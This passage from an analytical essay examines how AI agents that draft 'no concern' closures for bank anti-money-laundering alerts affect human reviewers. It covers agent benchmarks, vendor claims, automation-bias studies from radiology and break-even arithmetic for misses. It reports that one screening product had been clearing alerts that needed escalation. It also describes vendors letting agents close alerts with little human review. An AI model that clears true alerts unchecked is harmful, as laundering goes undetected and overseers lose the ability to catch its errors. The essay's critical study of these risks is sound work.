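An enforcement order cannot establish whether low prevalence caused the misses, because it has no record of how the same reviewers performed when true alerts were more common. TD Bank also had a long queue, thin staffing, weak training and incomplete records during overlapping periods, and any of these could have increased the misses.

The cases are a biased sample, too, because banks attract this much scrutiny when something has gone badly wrong, often after police have found the criminal by another route. An examiner who works back from a known launderer to the closed alerts sees the reviewers' misses but not the harmless alerts they closed correctly, and so can't estimate their criterion or *d*′. Hindsight also makes warning signs stand out. A payment to a firm called "jewels" looks more suspicious once the reader knows that the sender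 was moving $200 million.

Regulators also look for causes that a bank can be held responsible for. FinCEN based its case against TD Bank on problems that managers knew about and failed to fix, such as those with budgets, staffing and monitoring rules. It did not need to establish whether a well-trained reviewer with enough time would still have missed some true alerts because they were so rare. The omission of low prevalence from the official list of causes is therefore not evidence that it played no part.

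Low prevalence is also too common to explain why one bank fails and another does not. If few alerts are true at most large banks, then nearly every bank will have low prevalence, whether it reviews its alerts well or closes them badly.

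## How does an AI agent's first pass change what the reviewer sees?

Some banks now have an AI agent examine an alert before a person does. An agent is software built around a large language model that can look up records, run calculations and take several steps without further instructions. It recommends closing or escalating the alert and writes out its reasons. When it recommends closing, it produces a "no concern" draft. The reviewer then starts from a conclusion and selected evidence instead of the raw records, and may never see some alerts.

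### From alert to draft

OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a worked example for programmers, goes through the steps for one made-up customer. The customer, a home goods importer, receives cash deposits of $9,200, $9,500 and $9,800 in one day, then wires $28,200 abroad. The agent retrieves the customer's profile, transactions and the results of fixed checks for laundering patterns. The checks flag possible structuring and show that the wire moved out 98.9% of the cash deposited.

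The agent then fills in a form. It chooses one of three recommendations, from routine review to escalation, and adds a summary, findings with the transactions that support them, gaps in the information and suggested next steps. Ordinary code recalculates the totals and rejects the form if an amount is wrong or a cited transaction doesn't exist. A person decides whether anyone may start drafting a SAR.

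An agent in a bank also has to apply the bank's policy. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that stores policy as short, dated documents. For each alert, the system retrieves the relevant passages along with customer records, transactions and notes on similar past cases. The language model may cite only these items, and must separate evidence that supports its recommendation from evidence that contradicts it or is missing.

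Other products rely more on settings. UiPath's *Evelyn* describes an agent that compares customers' names with sanctions lists, using rules and thresholds that the bank can configure. The agent labels each possible match "false positive" or "needs more information" and writes a short justification for the audit trail. A person can review or change the decision.

For the restaurant with three cash deposits, a "no concern" draft might read, "First-week deposits of $18,300 are consistent with declared cash takings of about $18,000 a week. Last year's statements show the same Monday and Thursday pattern. Recommend closing." Every statement could be true and correctly cited, but the draft could still be wrong because the agent never looked at the relative's account. Automatic checks like OpenAI's examine the claims in a draft, so they catch an omission only if somebody has written a check for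 that pattern.

Reviewers used to write the closing note after looking at the records, but now the AI agent finishes one before they open any of them.

### First National Bank of Omaha

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), a Nebraska bank with $34.6 billion in assets, uses two agents from the software company Nasdaq Verafin, according to the vendor's case study, *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*. One handles sanctions alerts, and the other handles enhanced due diligence, the closer review that banks give to high-risk customers. Both jobs differ somewhat from reviewing money-laundering alerts, but many of the cases in each also reveal no problem.

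Hassouneh (2025), writing for the vendor in *Agentic AI*, explains that the agent recommends "Acknowledge" or "Review" for each sanctions alert, summarises evidence such as a mismatched location, and fills in the documentation. The due-diligence agent reads earlier case files, transactions, risk factors and the results of news searches. According to Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic EDD Analyst* (2026), a recommendation of no further investigation means the agent "is confident that this entity does not require additional human investigation". The reviewer who is supposed to check that recommendation therefore also sees advice that there is no need to look.

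Nasdaq Verafin reports that FNBO spends 50% less time on these alerts and reviews. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports a similar claim by the bank about its research into fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. Both claims come from organisations with a stake in the product, and neither measures accuracy. Reviewers could be saving time because they no longer copy data between systems, or because they check less.

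The only accuracy figure comes from David Dawson, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer, who says in Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce* that the agents "identify 100% of cases requiring further review" in the bank's quality assurance. The vendor doesn't say how many cases that was. If there were 20 and the agents found them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The figure also doesn't count cases sent for review unnecessarily, so an agent that sent every case would score 100%.

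Nasdaq Verafin has since added an agent for money-laundering alerts, starting with cash structuring, so this kind of software could now draft the review of the restaurant's alert.

### Who looks at the agent's closures?

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent gathers the records and writes a draft for each case, and a reviewer decides whether to approve it. Nasdaq Verafin describes its due-diligence agent this way, as a source of recommendations for human review.

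A bank can also let the agent close alerts on its own, so that people see only the ones it escalates. The Paypers' *Nasdaq Verafin expands Agentic AI Workforce for financial crime detection* reported that the vendor planned to offer this in the third quarter of 2026, with each bank choosing how much human oversight to keep. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* similarly recommends reserving manual work for the most complex exceptions and escalations, typically less than 15–20% of the total. It suggests that one person can supervise 20 or more agents.

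Bretton AI, another vendor, describes a fast-growing fintech company whose agent decides routine alerts and passes only high-risk cases to specialists. Escalations to those specialists fell by about 95%. The vendor gives no miss rate, so the fall could reflect fewer needless escalations, more missed cases, or both. In the invented queue from the first section, the reviewer escalated 92 of 1,000 alerts, and 40 of the 1,000 were true. A 95% cut would leave about 5 escalations, so at least 35 true alerts would be missed. But if nearly all of the fintech's earlier escalations were needless, the cut may not have caused any additional misses.

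As a compromise, the agent can close alerts while people check a sample of the closures. McKinsey recommends sampling because it costs less. Bretton AI's release notes, *The Bretton Ledger*, describe a setting that lets banks choose sampling rules for each outcome, so a bank could check closures more or less often than escalations. The same notes describe quality-control scorecards that AI fills in beforehand, so a person who checks the agent's work may start from another AI draft.

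Banks can use different arrangements for different alerts. For example, they could let an agent close sanctions alerts where the dates of birth are decades apart, and still have a person approve every closure on a high-risk customer.

### How often do agents get it wrong?

The closest published test to first-line alert review is L1 AML Bench, which Bretton AI released in December 2026. It gave 14 leading models 79 investigations. To pass a case, a model had to make the right decision about escalation and also produce an accurate, defensible record. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 40% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 37%, according to Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*

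The models agreed with human analysts on 65% of decisions, but only 28% of attempts combined a matching decision with adequate reasoning and documentation. More than half of the matching decisions therefore lacked adequate reasoning or documentation. The average pass rate fell to 13% on cases with ten or more counterparties. Every model failed the same 24 cases, so using a second of these models to check the first would not have produced a passing answer on any of them.

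In 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of incorrect decisions were errors of judgment, and the rest were errors in handling data. The models could often identify the warning signs and still reach the wrong conclusion. Eight of the 14 missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity. In a bank, a reviewer would see those missed cases as "no concern" drafts, if anyone saw them at all.

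Bretton sells AI services to banks, so it has an interest in the result. That interest could easily bias it against general-purpose models, because low scores for them make a specialised product look more necessary. With only 79 cases, each model's pass rate has a margin of error of around 11 percentage points, so the ranking at the top is uncertain. Competent analysts also sometimes disagree, so some of the 35% of decisions that didn't match may have been reasonable.

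The 65% agreement doesn't carry over to a live queue either, because when true alerts are rare, overall agreement is as poor a measure for agents as it is for human reviewers. A bank needs to know separately how many true alerts the agent catches and how many harmless ones it clears.

Specialised products make mistakes as well. Bretton said in its release notes that an upgrade to its screening product led to "fewer alerts that need escalation cleared automatically", which implies that the product had been clearing some of them. Cove Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, tested a related skill by giving models from four leading providers 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. Even the best model got one in three risk ratings wrong (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*).

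Giving a model better evidence seems to help. Torres and colleagues compared several ways of deciding which alerts to escalate:

| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Share of escalations that were suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules and thresholds | 78% | 18% |
| Machine learning on the transaction network | 71% | 46% |
| Language model alone | 60% | 31% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73% | 49% |
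| The same, with counterfactual checks | 75% | 53% |

A counterfactual check changes a fact and runs the model again. If a draft recommends escalating the restaurant because of the relative's matching deposits, removing those deposits from the file should weaken the recommendation. When the researchers removed a key piece of cited evidence, the full system adjusted properly 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the language model alone. So even the full system's decisions did not always rest on its stated reasons.

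All of these results come from synthetic data. The main dataset, SynthAML10, contains more than 16 million artificial transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated by a statistical model of confidential data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. Software also wrote its notes on past cases. The other data came from AMLSim, a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among artificial transactions. Real customer files are messier, so the improvement from retrieved evidence is more likely to carry over to a bank than the exact percentages. The best system still missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts.

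### When old closures are the answer key

A bank that tests an agent on its own alerts will probably compare the agent's decisions with those of its reviewers. But if low prevalence led the reviewers to miss true alerts, the bank will have recorded those misses as correct closures.

The invented reviewer from the first section escalated 32 of 40 true alerts and 60 of 960 harmless ones. A perfect agent would escalate only the 40 true alerts. If the reviewer's decisions were treated as correct, this agent would appear to have made 8 needless escalations and missed 60 true alerts. Its agreement rate would be 93.2%, while an agent that copied all the reviewer's decisions, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

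Using SARs as the yardstick solves only part of this problem. Suppose investigators correctly drop the 60 needless escalations and file SARs on the other 32. An agent that catches 30 of those 32, plus one of the 8 the reviewer missed, appears to catch 94% of true alerts but actually catches 31 of 40, or 78%.

Past closures can also shape the agent's decisions, because a bank may train a model on them or let the agent look them up as precedents. Torres and colleagues' design includes a "case memory" of earlier cases and their outcomes. They kept the answers to test cases out of this memory. This makes the test fairer, but it wouldn't correct a wrong closure already in a bank's files.

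A strict criterion makes reviewers miss true alerts that look only moderately suspicious, and a model trained on their decisions would learn to close similar alerts. A model trained on TD Bank's closures, for example, might treat a name containing "jewels" as a reliable sign of a harmless alert. Random misses would matter less, because a model trained on thousands of decisions could average out some of the errors.

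The problem can also grow once the agent is in use, because a mistaken draft that a reviewer approves is recorded as a correct closure and may support the next draft. Bretton AI says it checks its agents' research against verified reference data and uses reviewed outcomes to improve performance. The verified data can keep approved mistakes from supporting later drafts only if somebody established the right answers without relying on earlier closures. A simulator like AMLSim avoids this problem because its users know where the laundering is, but its cases are less realistic.

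### The split makes true alerts rarer among the closures

Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 500 are true. Its agent escalates 80% of the true alerts and clears 90% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented to illustrate what happens to prevalence.

| | True | Harmless | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 400 | 950 | 1,350 | 29.6% |
| Agent drafts "no concern" | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 | 1.2% |
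| All alerts | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5.0% |

Before the bank had the agent, one alert in 20 was true. With the agent, a reviewer who approves closures will find one true alert in about 87 drafts, while a reviewer who reads escalations will find nearly one in three. If the low-prevalence effect applies to alert review, the agent should weaken it for escalations and strengthen it for closures. A better agent would make true alerts even rarer among the closures. If it caught 95% of true alerts, only 25 of its 8,575 "no concern" drafts (0.3%) would be wrong.

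Reviewers have good reason to require stronger evidence before escalating one of these alerts, because the agent's recommendation is itself evidence that the alert is harmless. The next table gives rough estimates based on the formula for the best criterion. It assumes that the reviewer has a *d*′ of 2, treats a miss as ten times as bad as a needless escalation, uses the best criterion for each group of alerts, and judges each file independently of the agent.

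| Arrangement | Files people read | True alerts missed | Needless escalations after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 10,000 | 124 | 886 |
| Person approves every draft | 10,000 | 70 | 533 |
| Person sees only escalations | 1,350 | 117 | 370 |
| Person sees escalations and 5% of closures | about 1,780 | 115 | 378 |

The reviewer catches 47% of the true alerts among the "no concern" drafts, compared with 75% in the original queue. Total misses still fall because the agent and the reviewer each catch some alerts that the other would miss. Having people approve every draft prevents 47 more misses than having them read only the escalations, but they have to read another 8,650 files, or about 184 for each extra true alert found. Checking 5% of closures prevents hardly any misses directly, but it could reveal a problem with the agent.

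The table probably understates how many true alerts are missed when a person approves every draft. The agent and the reviewer look at many of the same records, so the true alerts that the agent clears are likely to look harmless to a person too. If the reviewer's *d*′ for those drafts is 1 instead of 2, a reviewer using the best criterion catches only 5 of the 100 true alerts. Total misses then rise from 70 to 112, almost as many as if nobody had read the closures.

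The benefit also depends on whether the reviewer judges each file afresh. If the reviewer simply approved every "no concern" draft, the bank would have 117 misses, the same number as if the agent had closed those alerts alone, but its records would include a person's approval for every closure.

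## Does a "no concern" draft make reviewers miss more?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking enough other evidence. A reviewer with this bias may approve a "no concern" draft on an alert they would have escalated if they had started from the raw records. But a draft can make reviewers worse on the alerts the agent gets wrong and still reduce total misses, because the agent also catches true alerts that reviewers would have closed. The two effects need separate measurements.

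No published experiment appears to have compared alert reviewers' misses with and without an agent's drafts. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people who read medical images with a computer's help.

### A message that says "Cancer Absent"

The closest test of a "no concern" message comes from Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*. They ran four experiments, each with 36 to 39 volunteers from a university panel, who looked for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. A simulated computer aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 normal images. The volunteers knew that cancers would be rare and that the aid would sometimes be wrong, but they got no feedback on their answers. They had to confirm each answer, so accidental answers should explain few of the misses.

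| Experiment | Message on flagged images | Message on all other images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed more cancers when every image carried a message than when only flagged images did, and the gap between misses on unflagged and flagged cancers was wider. Experiment 1, which showed a definite warning on flagged images and no message on the rest, had the fewest misses, and its volunteers did not raise more false alarms than the others.

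The words "Cancer Absent" in Experiment 3 gave the volunteers no more information than the absence of a flag in Experiment 1. In both experiments, 10 of the 190 unflagged images contained a cancer. Yet people were less willing to report a cancer on an unflagged image when the screen said "Cancer Absent". An agent that writes a draft for every alert is more like the aid in Experiments 3 and 4 than the aid in the first two.

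Some of this reliance on the aid was sensible, because about 5% of unflagged images contained a cancer, compared with 18% of flagged ones. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and *d*′ is 2, the best criterion under the earlier formula is about 0.7 higher for unflagged images than for flagged ones. The volunteers' criterion did differ strongly between flagged and unflagged images, while their *d*′ did not differ reliably.

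Every group worked with the aid, so the experiments can't show whether people who read "Cancer Absent" miss more than people with no aid. The case for definite wording is also weaker than the case for silence. Averaged over the experiments, misses did not differ reliably between "present" and "likely", and in Experiment 2 the volunteers missed more of the flagged cancers than the unflagged ones, a result Patterson and Kunar can't explain.

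### When the machine overlooks a cancer

Radiologists also miss more cancers when a machine tells them that an image is normal. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, analysed the readings of five radiologists who viewed the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, each image came with the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", which the researchers had chosen but presented as the result of an AI program. They labelled four of the cancers "Normal".

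The radiologists missed 2.7% of those four cancers when working alone and 21% to 33%, depending on the session, when given the false label. Each of these rates is based on only 20 readings, but the increase was statistically significant in all three sessions.

The radiologists missed 33% when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and 27% when they believed it would be deleted. That difference could be due to chance. But on healthy patients wrongly labelled "Abnormal", they ordered significantly more needless follow-ups when they believed the result would stay on file. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to disagree with a machine when the disagreement is on record. An alert reviewer who overrules a draft usually leaves a record of doing so.

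In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. Of the 14 cancers the system missed, readers found a median of 71% alone and 39% with the system. Bernstein and colleagues describe a similar 2004 result from Alberdi and others, who compared two groups of readers on cancers that a detection program had failed to mark. Readers without the program found 46% of the cancers, and readers with it found 21%.

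The NHS readers also correctly cleared more of the healthy women whom the system had wrongly flagged, 39% with AI and 21% without, so they were not simply obeying it. The system marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, and low scores may explain the improvement. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram whose highest score was 35%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, but only two did with AI. The low score may have reassured them. If so, a draft that mentions a warning sign and then plays it down could also reassure someone reviewing money-laundering alerts.

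There is a little eye-tracking evidence that readers also looked less actively. On the cancers that the system missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points a second with AI and 0.47 without. The difference is small, and it doesn't show whether they skipped the part of the image with the cancer.

These experiments contained many more machine errors than a good system would make. The system used by the NHS readers missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set because the researchers chose cases to include many errors. The results are better evidence that professionals can be misled than of how often they are misled at work.

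#### Does experience help?

Experience seems to reduce automation bias without removing it. In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from a purported AI system. According to Sánchez's review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced scored 82% and 46%, respectively.

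Nobody in that experiment worked without suggestions, so part of the drop could be because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder. The figures are also not miss rates, because some of the wrong suggestions were grades that were too high. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow those, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

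False warnings can affect experienced people much less than inexperienced ones. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans, half of which included a false warning from AI. Working alone, the three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 63% of their ratings of the spots the AI had wrongly flagged. With the warning, this fell to 23%. The three most experienced readers were certain in 63% of their ratings with or without the warning.

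None of the AI's errors in that experiment was a missed aneurysm, so the results apply to needless escalations. But the readers' comments are relevant to "no concern" drafts. Many trusted that the makers had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss. Some also said that having AI results encourages complacency.

### Moving towards the machine's criterion

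People who follow a machine too readily might make more errors of every kind, or their criterion might shift towards the machine's, so that they make more of one kind of error and fewer of the other. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) draw this distinction in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, and their results look mainly like a shift of criterion.

Three radiologists read 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital. Half came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two of the three read each mammogram separately, and if either flagged it, two of them discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. They read all the mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The *d*′ and *c* values in the table are calculated as if each team were a single judge.

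| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women cleared | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study radiologists alone | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Original screeners | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.9 |

With AI, the radiologists caught 16 cancers that they had missed before, but missed 39 that they had caught before. They also cleared 71 more healthy women, so their total errors fell from 196 to 148. They were better at telling women with cancer from healthy women, but missed more cancers because they had become stricter about flagging a case. The average time to double-read a case fell from 21 seconds to 13.

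Readers who changed their decisions after seeing the AI's results nearly always changed them from positive to negative. The first readers changed 66 decisions to negative and 2 to positive, and the second readers changed 102 to negative and 4 to positive. Of the 168 changes to negative, 57 were for women who had cancer. Almost all were on images that the reader had given the lowest grade of suspicion among those flagged. If alert reviewers behave similarly, a draft will most often change their minds on true alerts that look only moderately suspicious.

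With AI, the radiologists missed 23 more cancers and recalled 71 fewer healthy women, or about three fewer needless recalls per extra miss. But half of the women in the study had cancer. If the same percentages applied to 1,000 alerts of which 4% were true, reviewers would miss about 2.4 more true alerts and escalate about 180 fewer false ones, or 74 fewer per extra miss. Many banks might accept that trade-off, although the percentages would probably change at such a low prevalence.

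#### Why the original screeners are a poor comparison

The original screeners found 61% of these cancers in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The study radiologists, reading without AI, found 81% in a set where half of the cases had cancer. This looks like the low-prevalence effect, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues attribute the difference to readers gradually realising how common cancer was in the set.

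Prevalence may well explain part of the difference, but the two groups consisted of different radiologists. Only the original screeners had information on earlier biopsies and symptoms, and only their decisions affected real patients. The original screeners' *d*′ was almost twice as high, so something besides the criterion must have differed.

The diagnoses also favour the original screeners. If they recalled a woman, further tests could confirm her cancer, but if they missed a cancer that took more than two years to come to light, the data counted the woman as healthy. A study radiologist who spotted that cancer would be scored as raising a false alarm. Using SARs to label true alerts has the same weakness.

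The comparison with and without AI is better, because the same radiologists read the same images. But the AI session always came second, so some of the change could have come from practice or from radiologists feeling they had recalled too many women the first time.

### What do written reasons add to a bare label?

The aids discussed so far gave a label, a score or a mark on an image, whereas a "no concern" draft also includes reasons. Fluent reasons could make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, or they could help the reviewer see why it is wrong. Sánchez considers the first possibility plausible, because assured language can convey more confidence than the evidence supports, but found no study that tested it directly.

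Written advice can mislead doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

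Doctors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

Written cases are closer to alert files than mammograms are, so this is probably the most relevant experiment with professionals. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no group that got a diagnosis without reasons.

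Doctors don't always follow written advice, even when it is good. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and others in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have used it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why they gained so little.

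*From Text to Trust* (2025) tests added text more directly. Participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime, with help from an AI model's predictions. The researchers compared three treatments, including two that presented a language model's written analysis in different ways. Accuracy and over-reliance, meaning how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong, did not differ significantly between the treatments. This is weak evidence that the way written analysis is presented matters little, though the study could have missed a modest effect.

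Reviewers may miss less when they can check the AI's reasons at a glance. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the AI was deliberately set to give a wrong answer, they showed automation bias in 36% of cases without an explanation and in about 17% when the system highlighted the parts of the image behind its answer. Bernstein's radiologists missed 33% of the cancers wrongly labeled "Normal" when the program drew no boxes, and 21% when it drew boxes around suspicious areas in other images. The session with boxes always came last, though, so practice may have contributed.

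Evidence for a "no concern" draft is harder to highlight, because the claim is that there is nothing to find. A reviewer could check the figures in the restaurant draft in a minute, but could discover the relative's account only by doing the search that the draft was supposed to save. Listing the records that the agent opened would help only if the reviewer noticed which ones were missing. I therefore expect written reasons to protect reviewers better against false statements than against omissions, but no experiment has tested this in banks.

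Research with alert reviewers has so far relied on their opinions. Zhang and colleagues report that the three analysts in OCBC's money-mule project said the language model's narratives reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts and drew their attention to warning signs they might not normally monitor. Less effort could mean that analysts copy less data or think less about each case.

Cybersecurity alert reviewers seem aware of the danger. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), they ranked over-reliance on language models as a bigger concern than the models' invented facts, and one argued for tuning the models to lean towards false positives. The study proposes, as future work, an experiment with senior and junior analysts, with and without a model's help. For fraud, *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether an agent that writes a verdict and reasons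 improves on the underlying detection model.

### Why total misses can still fall

A machine's errors can mislead people even if they do better with its help overall. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, measured both effects together. They analysed data from 163 people who looked for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. One group worked unaided, while two other groups sometimes saw a red circle around one letter. When there was a T, the circle marked it 75% of the time for one of these groups and 25% for the other.

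| | No circles | Circle right 25% of the time | Circle right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targets found | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Targets found when the circle was on the wrong letter | – | 62% | 42% |

With the reliable circle, people found more targets overall but far fewer of those it failed to mark. With the unreliable one, they did about as well on the unmarked targets as people with no circles. People relied more on the reliable circle, so each of its errors was more likely to make them miss a target. As a bank's agent improves, its wrong drafts may therefore become rarer but harder for reviewers to catch.

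A poor aid doesn't necessarily increase total misses either. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested 645 people without medical training on 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. The aid correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group. None of the aided groups differed reliably from an unaided group in the share of cancers missed, though people with the most accurate aid had a higher *d*′. Telling people how accurate the aid was did not reduce their misses and led to more false alarms. The unaided group had only 44 people, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

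The best evidence on total misses comes from breast screening at its natural prevalence. Sánchez reports that in the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, while the usual two readers without AI found 73.8%. Both methods cleared 98.5% of healthy women, and AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. Detection also rose with AI from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screens in a German study of 463,094 women, and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark's national programme, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

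These results don't rule out automation bias. The radiologists may well have missed more of the cancers that the AI overlooked, but found enough others to make up for it. Less experienced people may gain most from AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study of radiologists in Singapore, senior trainees found 64% of cancers with AI and 55% without it, while the consultants' gain of two percentage points could be due to chance.

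Al-Bazzaz's radiologists missed more cancers with AI because, unaided, they had found a larger share of them than the AI did. The original screeners had found a smaller share than the AI, so moving towards its results would have reduced their misses. A bank therefore needs to know what share of true alerts its reviewers catch unaided before it can judge whether an agent would help.

### When would a draft do more harm than good?

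In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, 500 are true. The agent escalates 400 of these and wrongly writes "no concern" drafts for the other 100. Suppose that reviewers without an agent would catch 70% of all true alerts, but only 40 of those 100. Suppose also that reviewers with the agent accept all its escalations but catch only 20 of those 100, half as many as they would alone.

| True alerts caught | 400 that the agent escalates | 100 with "no concern" drafts | All 500 |
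|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 310 | 40 | 350 (70%) |
| Reviewers with drafts | 400 | 20 | 420 (84%) |

The drafts cause 20 extra misses, but total misses fall from 150 to 80. Researchers who looked only at wrong drafts would conclude that the agent was harmful, while those who looked only at totals would not detect any automation bias.

Let *a* be the share of true alerts that the agent escalates, *r* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *u* the share of true alerts that reviewers would catch alone. If reviewers accept all the agent's escalations, together they catch

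*a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

With this agent, that is 0.8 + 0.2*r*. Even if reviewers approve every "no concern" draft unread (*r* = 0), they and the agent catch 80% of true alerts, which is more than the assumed 70%. With an agent that catches only half of the true alerts, the result is 0.5 + 0.5*r*, so *r* must exceed 0.4 for the bank to catch more than before. In general, the agent reduces misses if

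*r* > (*u* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

| Share of true alerts the agent escalates | Share of its errors that reviewers must catch to match 70% |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | None |
| 60% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 57% |

The NHS readers found 39% of the cancers that their AI system missed. If alert reviewers did equally well, they would fall just short of the 70% break-even point with an agent that catches half of the true alerts, and comfortably exceed it with one that catches 60%. They might do worse, because only 1.2% of "no concern" drafts in the invented queue are wrong, and people who rarely see an error have little reason to look for one. A bank could also raise *r* by changing when reviewers see the draft. Kunar (2022) found in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that people missed less when they searched before seeing the aid's marks.

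Assuming that reviewers accept every escalation favors the agent. Reviewers who did so would also forward the 950 harmless alerts that the agent escalates in the example, and those who try to weed them out will reject some true alerts too. Even when the circle was reliable, Moher's participants missed 11% of the targets it marked correctly. If reviewers approved every "no concern" draft and rejected one in eight of the agent's correct escalations, they would catch 350 of the 500 true alerts, the same number as without the agent.

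## What reduces the misses, and at what cost?

Psychologists have tried many ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most have failed or led to more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) summarises seven that Wolfe and colleagues tested in 2007. These included slowing people down, having two people search together and adding other targets that appeared more often. According to the paper, only short bursts of frequent targets raised detection.

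*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched X-rays of bags, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. Every so often they searched a burst of 40 bags, half of which contained a target, and got feedback after each one. They then missed no larger a share of targets in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. But false alarms rose too and *d*′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly lowered the criterion. The bursts also added at least a fifth to the work, and such effects fade within a few dozen images. In later tests on cytologists and newly trained airport screeners, bursts raised *d*′ as well, so the extra detections may not always bring as many false alarms.

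Chen and Howe credit the 2007 study with a second, partial success. People got better at finding a rare tool when they were often shown another kind of tool. But putting a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

Another team removed the low-prevalence effect by asking people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. This method is little use in practice because it flags something in every picture. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned. Similarly, a reviewer who has to name the most suspicious transaction before deciding might pick the right one and still close the alert.

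*Errors in visual search* suggests that the effect persists because misses of clearly visible targets seem to be almost entirely random. Such misses may be hard to reduce without spending more time and attention.

### Motivation, rewards and choosing the right people

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* used five experiments to test whether volunteers would do better if they cared more. Each group had 20 people, and 4% of the 500 images contained a target.

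| What the volunteers were told or did | Images | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told they missed about 40% of cancers, when most people miss 20% | Mammograms | Fewer | More |
| Told they made more of both errors than most people | Mammograms | No reliable change | More |
| Signed a pledge to do their best | Letters | Fewer | No reliable change |
| Signed the same pledge | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change |
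| Read an appeal about saving lives | Mammograms | Fewer | No reliable change |

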